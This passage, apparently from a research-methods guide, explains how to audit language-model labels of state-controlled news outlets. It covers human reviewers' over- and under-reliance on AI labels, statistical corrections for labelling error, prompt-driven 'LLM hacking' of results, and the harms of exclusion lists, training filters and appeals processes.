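The two errors can cancel out in a published total. In the earlier example of 10,000 outlets, the labeller correctly flagged 450 outlets, wrongly flagged 475, and missed 50 controlled ones. Suppose a reviewer checks every flag and keeps 73.4 percent of the correct ones and 35.7 percent of the wrong ones, the rates at which participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment used the AI's verdicts. The final list would contain about 330 controlled outlets and 170 independent ones. Its total of 500 would match the true number of controlled outlets,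 but about a third of the entries would be wrong and 170 controlled outlets would be missing.

A real reviewer's rates would differ, and choosing to do more research is not the same as rejecting a label. But a team could easily take a plausible total as a sign that its review had worked.

### Measuring how often reviewers switch

A reviewer who agrees with the model has not necessarily relied on it. Someone who already knew that the BBC was independent would have given that answer without help. To detect reliance, an auditor has to record the reviewer's judgement before showing the label, then look at the outlets on which the two disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out this approach, which yields two rates:

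abandonment rate = correct first judgements dropped after a wrong label ÷ all correct first judgements followed by a wrong label

correction rate = wrong first judgements fixed after a right label ÷ all wrong first judgements followed by a right label

An ideal reviewer would have an abandonment rate of 0 percent and a correction rate of 100 percent. Researchers usually report 1 minus the abandonment rate, which they call "relative self-reliance", and they call the correction rate "relative AI reliance". The numbers in this table are invented.

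| First judgement | Model's label | Outlets | Judgements changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 270 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 33 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |

After seeing the labels, the reviewer abandoned 12 of the 40 correct judgements on which the labeller was wrong (30 percent) and corrected 33 of the 60 mistaken judgements on which it was right (55 percent). This raised the reviewer's correct judgements from 310 to 331 out of 400. The labeller alone was right about 330 outlets, so the review improved the final list by only one outlet.

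Other studies define these terms differently. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that match the person's final decision. In this example, that would be 42 out of 70, or 60 percent. The label changed the reviewer's mind in only 12 of those 42 cases, and the reviewer was already wrong in the other 30. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted the same kinds of cases.

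An auditor should also calculate both rates separately for "state-controlled" and "independent" labels. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people trust advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. An analyst who already suspects that an outlet is state-controlled might accept a wrong "state-controlled" label but dispute a correct "independent" one, and a single average would hide the difference.

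### An aircraft-identification experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias in a national-security task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

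Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on a few identifying features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most test rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

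Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. Their response to AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve, and they argue that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little overestimate it, and those who know more understand its limits.

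These figures count every change of answer, including corrections of mistakes, so a low switching rate could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Evidence in an appendix supports good judgement as the explanation for some participants. Among those who did poorly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. The result is less certain for participants with the most AI background, because three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1.

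Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. Someone in that position may sensibly take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, but an analyst who knows a country's media well has more to lose by deferring to it.

The experiment shows that a recommendation given without evidence can lead people to change a judgement they have just made. A binary label such as "controlled" or "independent" could have the same effect on an analyst. Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public by arguing that fairly junior military staff would do this identification task and that there is no reason to expect them to judge differently. The argument is weaker for media analysts, who may have years of experience with the outlets they review.

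The aircraft task also differs from media research in ways that could raise or lower reliance. An analyst has time to look up ownership records, which should make wrong labels easier to catch. But an analyst may also read a persuasive explanation and have a view about the outlet's country, and the aircraft task involved neither. The experiment also couldn't measure omissions, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers. The percentages therefore can't predict how often media analysts would accept a wrong label.

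### Suggested labels in text annotation

Text annotation is closer to an analyst's work. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people online to tag excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options on the form.

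Annotators who saw suggestions spent an average of between 66 and 79 seconds on an excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who did not, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple checks of their understanding about as often as the unassisted group.

GPT-4's suggestions changed the annotators' labels much more than their speed. The overlap between their labels and GPT-4's was 40 percent without suggestions and between 81 and 87 percent with them, even when the suggestions were marked as AI-generated. The unassisted group applied the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data to 4 excerpts, while one group that saw suggestions applied it to 19. That difference is enough to change a study's account of why people got vaccinated.

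The choice of reference labels also changed GPT-4's apparent performance. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were the same both times. An auditor who built a reference list by asking experts to approve a model's labels could inflate the model's score in the same way. The unassisted labels were not necessarily right, since the task was subjective and people often disagreed. Some suggestions may have improved the labels, but the experiment had no objective answers to check them against.

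*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) reported larger gains on a task closer to state-media labelling. Three annotators first worked without help to identify the main propaganda technique in tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine. In a second round, they saw phrases that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had picked out as propaganda, each labelled with a technique.

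| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, three broad categories | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, individual techniques | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Average time per tweet | 152 seconds | 41 seconds |

The suggestions may not have caused all of this improvement. The two rounds used different samples of tweets, and the researchers replaced the most experienced annotator before the second round. The other two had already practised on the first sample, and Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the time saved. A separate group working without suggestions in the second round would have shown how much the practice contributed.

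The researchers hid the model's overall label for each tweet to keep the annotators' decisions independent, but the visible phrases often revealed it. In tweets with at least three such phrases, the technique attached to the first one matched the hidden label 77 percent of the time. The annotators' majority choice agreed with the hidden label at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. No two annotators agreed in a tenth of cases. For these, the researchers used a randomly chosen model prediction as the human label, which may have raised the kappa.

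The study also can't show whether suggestions cause people to see propaganda where there is none, because an earlier project had already classed every tweet as propaganda. Nor can it show how people respond when the model misses propaganda, because the researchers removed all 94 tweets in which the model had found none before the second round began. They judged that 30 of those tweets clearly contained some.

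### Whether agreement means better labels

A model's label can make reviewers agree more often without making them more accurate. Suppose two reviewers sort outlets into two categories, each judging 80 percent correctly and making unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 68 percent of the outlets. Now suppose each adopts a model's label 70 percent of the time, whatever the outlet, and the model is also right 80 percent of the time. Their agreement rises to about 84 percent because they often copy the same answer, but each is still right only 80 percent of the time.

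Sahitaj and colleagues' results are consistent with annotators deferring to the model, but dividing a tweet into phrases may also have helped them notice techniques they would have missed. To check whether it did, someone would have to score both rounds against labels from experts who never saw the model's suggestions. For state media, an auditor could also show two reviewers the same label for some outlets and opposite labels for others. If the reviewers usually agree when they see the same label and rarely do when the labels differ, they are probably deferring to the model.

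Schroeder and colleagues point out that high agreement among annotators assisted by a model is a good sign only if the model's interpretation is more correct than the annotators' own. This matters most for categories such as "state-aligned", where the model may apply a different definition from the research team's. Reviewers could gradually adopt the model's definition without anyone deciding to change the team's.

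### Rejecting correct labels

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. One figure was right, but confirming it required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent gave the right answer. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by changing the BBC's correct "independent" label because the World Service receives government money.

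Participants who distrusted AI rejected more correct figures, but they also caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers had made four of the last seven figures wrong, which favoured suspicious participants. With a labeller that was right 95 percent of the time, the same suspicion could make analysts less accurate.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people working with a language model had an under-reliance rate of 65 percent when their trust in it was low and an over-reliance rate of 56 percent when it was high. The researchers then gave people with low trust an argument for the model's answer and people with high trust an argument against it. Under-reliance fell to 44 percent and over-reliance to 42 percent. A labelling tool could similarly show trusting reviewers the best evidence against each flag.

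In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the nine-country survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets had scored higher in practice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. The cadets also took part three years later than the public. Training may have helped, though the study did not test its effect directly.

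The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, five times as often as the public followed wrong advice. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice, about 1,560 and 524. If they included every such round, participants who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting correct advice. The reported rates of switching to a wrong answer, 8 and 18 percent, would also be too low, because participants who had already given the wrong answer couldn't switch to it.

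None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts, professional fact-checkers or content moderators. Experience might help them catch wrong labels, but it could also make them too quick to overrule correct ones.

### Review procedures

Asking reviewers to judge an outlet before they see the model's label reduces deference, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answers first, and some still switched to wrong ones. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes an experiment in which people received AI advice only on request or after a delay. They relied less on wrong advice but did not perform better overall, perhaps because they also used good advice less. Recording a first judgement is still worthwhile because an auditor needs it to calculate the two switching rates.

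Studies that show people evidence without a verdict have had mixed results. Kornowicz asked people to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Giving participants arguments for and against, without a recommendation, did not significantly improve their estimates, and they paid little attention to the arguments. An earlier experiment on house prices by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz cites, found that a similar approach improved decisions. Ownership records may be more useful than the evidence in either study, since a reviewer can check them. But if the model selects the records, it can still influence the reviewer's verdict by leaving some out.

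The form of the evidence also affects how analysts respond to a label. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. If a model quotes the sentence about board appointments and links to the statute, the reviewer can check it in a minute, whereas a paragraph of argument may only make the label sound more convincing.

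Seeding errors, or deliberately inserting wrong labels, is a good way to measure how many a reviewer catches, but it may not make the reviewer more careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three figures were all wrong for some participants and all right for others, which made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. Nobody told participants about the errors, which may explain the result. When Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and one that was always wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, the rates were 38 and 48 percent, so people did not learn which model to trust.

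A team should therefore tell reviewers about a seeded error soon after they accept it, and remove it from the data. Seeded errors also need to resemble the labeller's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules. Labelling Xinhua "independent" would be too easy to catch. Labelling a publicly funded but editorially independent broadcaster "state-controlled" would better test whether the reviewer applies the definition.

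Accepting a label and changing it should take equal effort. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply the right figure for every error they reported, participants reported fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures. Participants also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not fall. A team that requires a written reason only for overruling the model should expect its analysts to accept more labels too. Requiring one sentence of evidence for every decision would avoid favouring either answer.

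None of these studies tested a second reviewer who could not see the model's suggestion, but the labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment show why it should be hidden. Suppose the first reviewer accepts 36 percent of the model's wrong flags, and a second, who sees only the outlet's name and the definition, independently makes the same mistake on 20 percent. Both would then mislabel 7 percent of the wrongly flagged outlets, and their disagreements would reveal the first reviewer's other errors. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers relied on the same misleading web page.

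The second reviewer should also receive outlets the model did not flag, mixed in with the others, to catch omissions. In the 10,000-outlet example, a random sample of 500 unflagged outlets would contain only about three of the 50 the labeller missed. The team could find more by adding outlets of the kind the labeller is likely to miss, such as private newspapers in countries where governments often control the press without owning it.

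## How to run an audit and correct published figures

An audit scores a labeller against careful human judgements on a sample of outlets. An analyst can then use the results to correct a figure based on the labels. The auditor should settle most of the design before seeing the model's answers, because choosing the outlets or the reference list afterwards can make almost any labeller look good or bad.

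### Choosing the claim, the outlets and the reference

The auditor starts by writing down one claim, one unit and one date. For example, "a government controlled this outlet's editorial decisions on 1 November 2026" is a claim that can be checked against evidence. The unit is whatever the analyst counts, such as outlets, articles or citations. If the model labels articles, the auditor needs reference labels for articles, because a list of state-controlled outlets can't show whether a particular story favours a government.

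The auditor has to score the labels against a reference that measures what the claim is about. State Media Monitor's list suits a claim about editorial control, but NewsGuard's scores don't, because they measure reliability. Reference lists disagree, so the auditor should also score the labels against a second one. Ordinary private newspapers may be on neither list, and people will have to research who controls them.

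The auditor draws the sample from the same collection that the analyst will label. A simple random sample would contain few controlled outlets and few from small countries, so it's better to divide the collection by country, language, prominence and likely level of control, then draw at random within each group. The level of control isn't known in advance for most outlets, but the auditor can use the model's first-pass flag to estimate it. The auditor must record each outlet's chance of selection, because some of the corrections described below depend on it.

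Two people who know the country's media then code each outlet separately, without seeing the model's label, which could anchor their judgment. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of a different kind of AI judge, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. Coders also need a way to record that the evidence is inconclusive. The final scoring should exclude any outlets used to improve the prompt.

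All this takes time, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that coding by hand can be cheaper for small projects. An analyst with 300 outlets may not need a language model to label them.

### Freezing and testing the labeller

Before scoring, the auditor fixes the model version, the prompt, the settings, any search tool and the rule for turning answers into labels. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of published studies, found that many didn't report how they turned a model's free-text answers into labels, although the choice can affect the results. A company can change or withdraw a closed model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, favour open-weight models partly because researchers can save a version and run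 it again.

The auditor then runs the frozen prompt on the whole sample and adds the three tests already described: name swaps on identical articles, reworded prompts and repeats of the original prompt. For the reworded prompts, *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* proposes measuring inter-prompt reliability, the average agreement between pairs of prompts that mean the same thing. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat each run as one draw from a range of possible results, and recommend reporting the centre and spread of that range.

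A narrow spread across prompts doesn't mean the figure is right. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model estimated the share of texts opposing abortion at between 37.1 and 53.9 percent, depending on the prompt. Human coders put it at 67.5 percent. An analyst who published that range as a margin of error would have excluded the human figure.

### What to report

For each country and language, the auditor should publish the number of correct flags, wrong flags, missed outlets and correctly unflagged outlets, with an uncertainty interval for each error rate. The intervals matter most for small groups. A labeller that wrongly flags none of 40 independent outlets from one country could still have a false positive rate of about 7 percent there.

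Articles from the same outlet are not independent, so treating them as separate cases makes the interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) drew many comparisons from each scientific paper, so it resampled whole papers 10,000 times. An auditor can resample whole outlets in the same way.

An audit should report the cases on which coders disagreed. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that having a senior expert settle every disagreement hides ambiguity that may be meaningful. Suppose two coders examine 400 outlets, agree that 16 are controlled and 376 are independent, and disagree about 8. The controlled share is 4 percent if all the disputed outlets are independent and 6 percent if all are controlled. The auditor should publish both figures, name the eight outlets and give each coder's reasons.

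The auditor should also list every model and prompt tried, including those discarded.

### Correcting a count

In the earlier example, a labeller flagged 925 of 10,000 outlets, or 9.25 percent, when only 5 percent were state-controlled. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is the share of independent outlets that the labeller correctly leaves unflagged, here 95 percent. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

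true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

With a recall of 90 percent, the corrected share is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85 = 5 percent. The correction recovers the true total of 500 but doesn't show which of the 925 flags are wrong.

An auditor has to estimate recall and specificity from a sample, and when the category is rare, small errors in specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If the 95 percent specificity was estimated from 200 independent outlets, its margin of error would be about 3 points. A specificity of 92 percent would give a corrected rate of 1.5 percent, or about 150 outlets, while 98 percent would give 8.2 percent, or about 820 outlets. Cutting the margin to 1 point would take roughly 1,800 independent outlets.

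Recall matters much less here. Raising it from 85 to 95 percent lowers the corrected rate only from 5.3 to 4.7 percent, so most of the human coding should go to independent outlets. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the human-coded sample between the two groups to make the interval as short as possible.

With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three items, and three of the four rates corrected with it were below zero. The correction also fails when a labeller flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker that raised no flags in one batch, which left nothing to correct. If a checker misses most problems, a rate of zero is almost no evidence of how common they are.

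### When error rates differ between countries

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that recall and specificity are the same throughout the collection. Suppose the 10,000 outlets come from two countries with equal numbers of controlled outlets. The labeller correctly flags 90 percent of the controlled outlets in both countries, but wrongly flags 2 percent of independent outlets in Country A and 8 percent in Country B.

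| | Country A | Country B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly controlled | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Flagged | 320 | 605 | 925 |
| Estimate with one shared correction | 82 | 418 | 500 |
| Estimate with separate corrections | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The shared correction gets the total right but makes the comparison between the countries worse. Country B has 1.9 times as many flags as Country A, but after the correction it appears to have five times as many controlled outlets. The formula subtracts too many false alarms from Country A's count and too few from Country B's.

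Using a shared correction can also mislead with real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to test questions. In biology, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1) for each group. J is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses, and corrected figures become much less certain as it falls.

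A shared correction can be unsafe even when the values of J are similar, as Fiedler notes. A labeller with 87 percent recall and a 2 percent false positive rate in one country has the same J as one with 93 percent and 8 percent in another, but a shared correction would still distort the comparison. The auditor should compare recall and the false positive rate separately. If the budget is too small to code a large enough sample in each country, the analyst should publish only the total.

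An analyst cannot use one model's error rates to correct another model's labels. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model, even from among the leading ones, amounts to choosing a particular pattern of errors.

### Combining model labels with a human-coded sample

Two newer methods avoid assuming that error rates are the same everywhere. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure how far the model's labels overcount or undercount in a human-coded sample, then subtract that error from the figure for the whole collection:

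corrected share = share flagged in the collection − (share flagged in the sample − share controlled in the sample)

Suppose people code 400 outlets drawn at random from the 10,000. The labeller flagged 37 (9.25 percent), and the coders find that 20 (5 percent) are controlled. The labeller overcounts by 4.25 percentage points, so subtracting that from its 9.25 percent gives the corrected figure of 5 percent.

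The method requires a random sample from the same collection, though Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some cases where the sample and the collection differ. The labeller must also be independent of the sample, so an analyst who adjusted the prompt until it did well on those 400 outlets can't use them for the correction.

Adding the model's labels doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In this example the margin of error is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 from the 400 human labels alone, because the labeller makes so many mistakes relative to the number of controlled outlets. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight given to the model's labels. The best weight here is about a half, which cuts the margin to 1.6 points. Without the model, people would have to code about 660 outlets to match that margin.

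Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the auditor code some kinds of outlet more heavily than others. A statistical model first predicts each outlet's human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the country. For outlets that people have coded, the method then adjusts the prediction:

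adjusted value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

In the simplest version, the prediction is the language model's label, 1 for controlled and 0 for independent. Suppose people code one in five of the 925 flagged outlets and one in 25 of the 9,075 others, 548 in all, and find 95 wrong flags and 2 missed outlets. Each wrong flag they find gets a value of 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.2, or −4, and each missed outlet gets 0 + (1 − 0) ÷ 0.04, or 25. Every other outlet keeps its original 1 or 0. The 10,000 values add up to 500.

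Those values are meaningful only in totals and comparisons, because a value such as −4 cannot describe how controlled a single outlet is. The margin of error is about 0.9 points, half the margin that 548 randomly chosen human labels would give. This margin is approximate because the estimate of missed outlets rests on two cases, and a third would add 25 to the total.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) works even if the model's labels are badly biased, as long as the auditor knows every outlet's chance of selection and none is zero. A team that checks only flagged outlets breaks this rule. The whole collection also has to be available from the start, and the human labels have to be accurate. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses inaccurate human labels, which are likely for disputed outlets.

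Egami and colleagues tested DSL with 100 human labels per task. On one task, a model that identified misinformation correctly 78 percent of the time misestimated its prevalence by 9 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval around that estimate contained the true figure in fewer than 1 percent of trials. With DSL, the bias was close to zero and the interval contained the true figure 96 percent of the time. But the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so the model's labels added only a little precision.

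*Beyond Hard Labels* reports gains from using the model's probabilities in these corrections instead of its yes-or-no labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that combining several open-weight models recovered much of the precision lost in correcting the estimates.

### LLM hacking

An analyst can, by accident or on purpose, choose a model and prompt that lead to a false conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues called both cases "LLM hacking" and measured how often it occurs. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using 18 models and several prompts for each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another, first with human labels and then with the models' labels.

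Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so 50 percent of the time. Each figure averages two rates: how often a model's labels showed a difference that the human labels didn't support, and how often they missed or reversed one that the human labels did support. Random labels had an error rate of 53 percent, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance.

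Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68 percent of the hypotheses where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed it. An analyst who wanted to show that one country's media were more hostile than another's could probably find a prompt that produced that result.

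Human labels gave the best protection against errors. With 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues got false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 38 percent with uncorrected model labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20 percent, lower than for any method that used a model. DSL and a related method also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels.

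In a blog post, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card agrees that the choice of model and prompt can change results substantially but questions how the study counted errors. The study treated human labels as the truth, although a good model may sometimes be more accurate than the original coders. Many of the hypotheses were also artificial. Some, for example, compared texts that did and didn't contain a certain word, which could itself influence the model's label. Card would have put more weight on random splits of the texts, where any difference must be a false positive.

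These are good reasons not to treat 31 percent as the error rate for a typical study, and the models are also from 2025 or earlier. The artificial hypotheses are still relevant to state media because an analyst who compares countries is also comparing texts that differ in a feature the model can detect.

Card was surprised that DSL did slightly worse than human labels alone, and suspects that a few unusual cases distorted the average. In a study Card discusses, Yang, Xu and colleagues found that DSL usually needs 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helps. Small samples may explain part of Card's result, since DSL has to use the same few labels to estimate how reliable the model is. An analyst with only 100 human labels should compare the corrected estimate with the human-only one and publish both.

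*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent deliberate manipulation. The researcher publishes the prompt, settings, analysis and rules for handling invalid answers, then runs the study on the first suitable model released afterwards. The researcher can't adjust the prompt to suit that model because it doesn't exist yet when the prompt is published.

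They tested this with 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings on two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written reviews among scientific peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. The other was to judge which of two days' food records had fewer calories, where the correct answer should be the second day half the time. When a configuration produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 74 percent of cases for the reviews and 73 percent for the food records.

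Chance may explain part of the second figure. A configuration counted as successful manipulation if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31 percent of the time, so a result that passed by chance would fail on the next model about 69 percent of the time. The protocol is still useful because an analyst can also mislead readers by choosing a lucky result. An analyst who follows it must measure the new model's errors, but can reuse the human-coded outlets.

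### Who bears the errors

How accurate a label must be depends on how it will be used. Suppose wrongly flagging an outlet does harm F and missing a controlled one does harm M. Acting on a flag makes sense only if the probability that it is correct exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If a wrong flag is nine times as harmful as a miss, that probability must be above 90 percent. In the 10,000-outlet example, only 49 percent of flags are correct, so acting on them unchecked would make sense only if a miss did at least slightly more harm than a wrong flag.

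| Use | Who is harmed by a wrong flag | Who is harmed by a miss | What a correction can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published count | People whose views the figure links to a foreign state | Readers who underestimate the problem | The published figure |
| Warning label | The outlet | The outlet's readers | The label |
| Exclusion list | The outlet, and users who lose a source | Users who receive state claims without context | Future searches |
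| Training-data filter | Publishers, and users interested in the removed subjects | Users of the trained model | The next model |

The statistical corrections are enough for a published count if the analyst claims only a total. The analyst should print the raw figure beside the corrected figure and its interval, and release the list of outlets so that others can challenge individual entries.

A warning label makes a claim about one outlet, so adjusting a total cannot correct it. Someone would have to check every flag against evidence of state control before attaching a warning, and outlets the model missed would still have no warning.

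Exclusion lists are harder to assess because users don't see what is missing. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) suggests keeping sites tied to hostile states out of chatbots' search results. The non-profit asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model repeated the claim in about 70 percent of 128 answers. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers chose topics with few other sources.

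They also tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for one. But the number of answers that agreed with the Russian claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites mainly to gaps in credible coverage, and blocking the sites doesn't fill those gaps. Blocking them may also remove a useful clue about where a claim comes from. When asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Claude named Russian state media as its source and added that it had found no independent confirmation. If it had found the same claim on an unlisted site, it might not have added that warning.

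Wrongly excluding an independent outlet would do the most damage on these topics, where it may be the only outlet reporting from the area. Whoever makes the list can also become part of a political dispute. The Global Disinformation Index reports that in December 2025 the US State Department barred its chief executive, Clare Melford, from entering the country, and that a federal court later stayed the policy behind the ban.

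Filters on training data affect far more text. For *TildeOpen LLM*, a model covering 34 European languages, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) at the Latvian company Tilde first blocked websites linked to propaganda. They still found anti-Ukrainian and strongly pro-Russian material in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. The deleted groups made up about 5 percent of the Russian-language documents.

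The team had a good reason to go beyond a list of websites, since state-written text spreads to sites that no list covers. But the second filter selects documents by subject, without checking who wrote them or what they argue. It would delete both a Russian state agency's article about a battle in the war and an exiled newspaper's investigation of the same battle. If, say, 2 percent of the Russian documents were propaganda and the filter caught all of it, 60 percent of what it deleted would not be propaganda.

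The 5 percent of documents lost are concentrated in a few subjects, so Russian-speaking users could get worse answers about those, though the loss may do little harm to the model's grasp of Russian grammar. Bergmanis and colleagues give no error rates in their account of the filter. Before training, a developer could have Russian speakers read 400 deleted documents and 400 kept ones without knowing which were which. If most of the deleted documents turned out to be legitimate, the developer could check articles within those groups individually.

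### Appeals by labelled outlets

An outlet can't appeal against a label it doesn't know about. Anyone who publishes a warning or maintains an exclusion list should therefore notify the outlet and send it the definition, the evidence, the date of the judgement and the model's role in it. Whoever applied the label should supply the evidence. Otherwise a newspaper such as Nigeria's ThisDay has to prove that no foreign party controls it.

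A person who did not approve the original label should decide the appeal by a fixed deadline. Rerunning the model does not count as a review, because it may repeat the same mistake. The reviewer also has to look beyond official documents, since state-controlled outlets will appeal too, and some, like Anadolu, look independent in those documents.

If an outlet wins its appeal, the list's maker should publish the correction and send it to every company that uses the list. Otherwise, some chatbots could keep blocking the outlet after others have restored it. Labels should also expire unless someone renews them after a new check, because ownership and editorial control change. An individual publisher can do little about a training filter, since a successful appeal affects only the next model. Before training begins, developers should therefore publish the filter's rules and a sample of what it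 removes, so that publishers can object in time.
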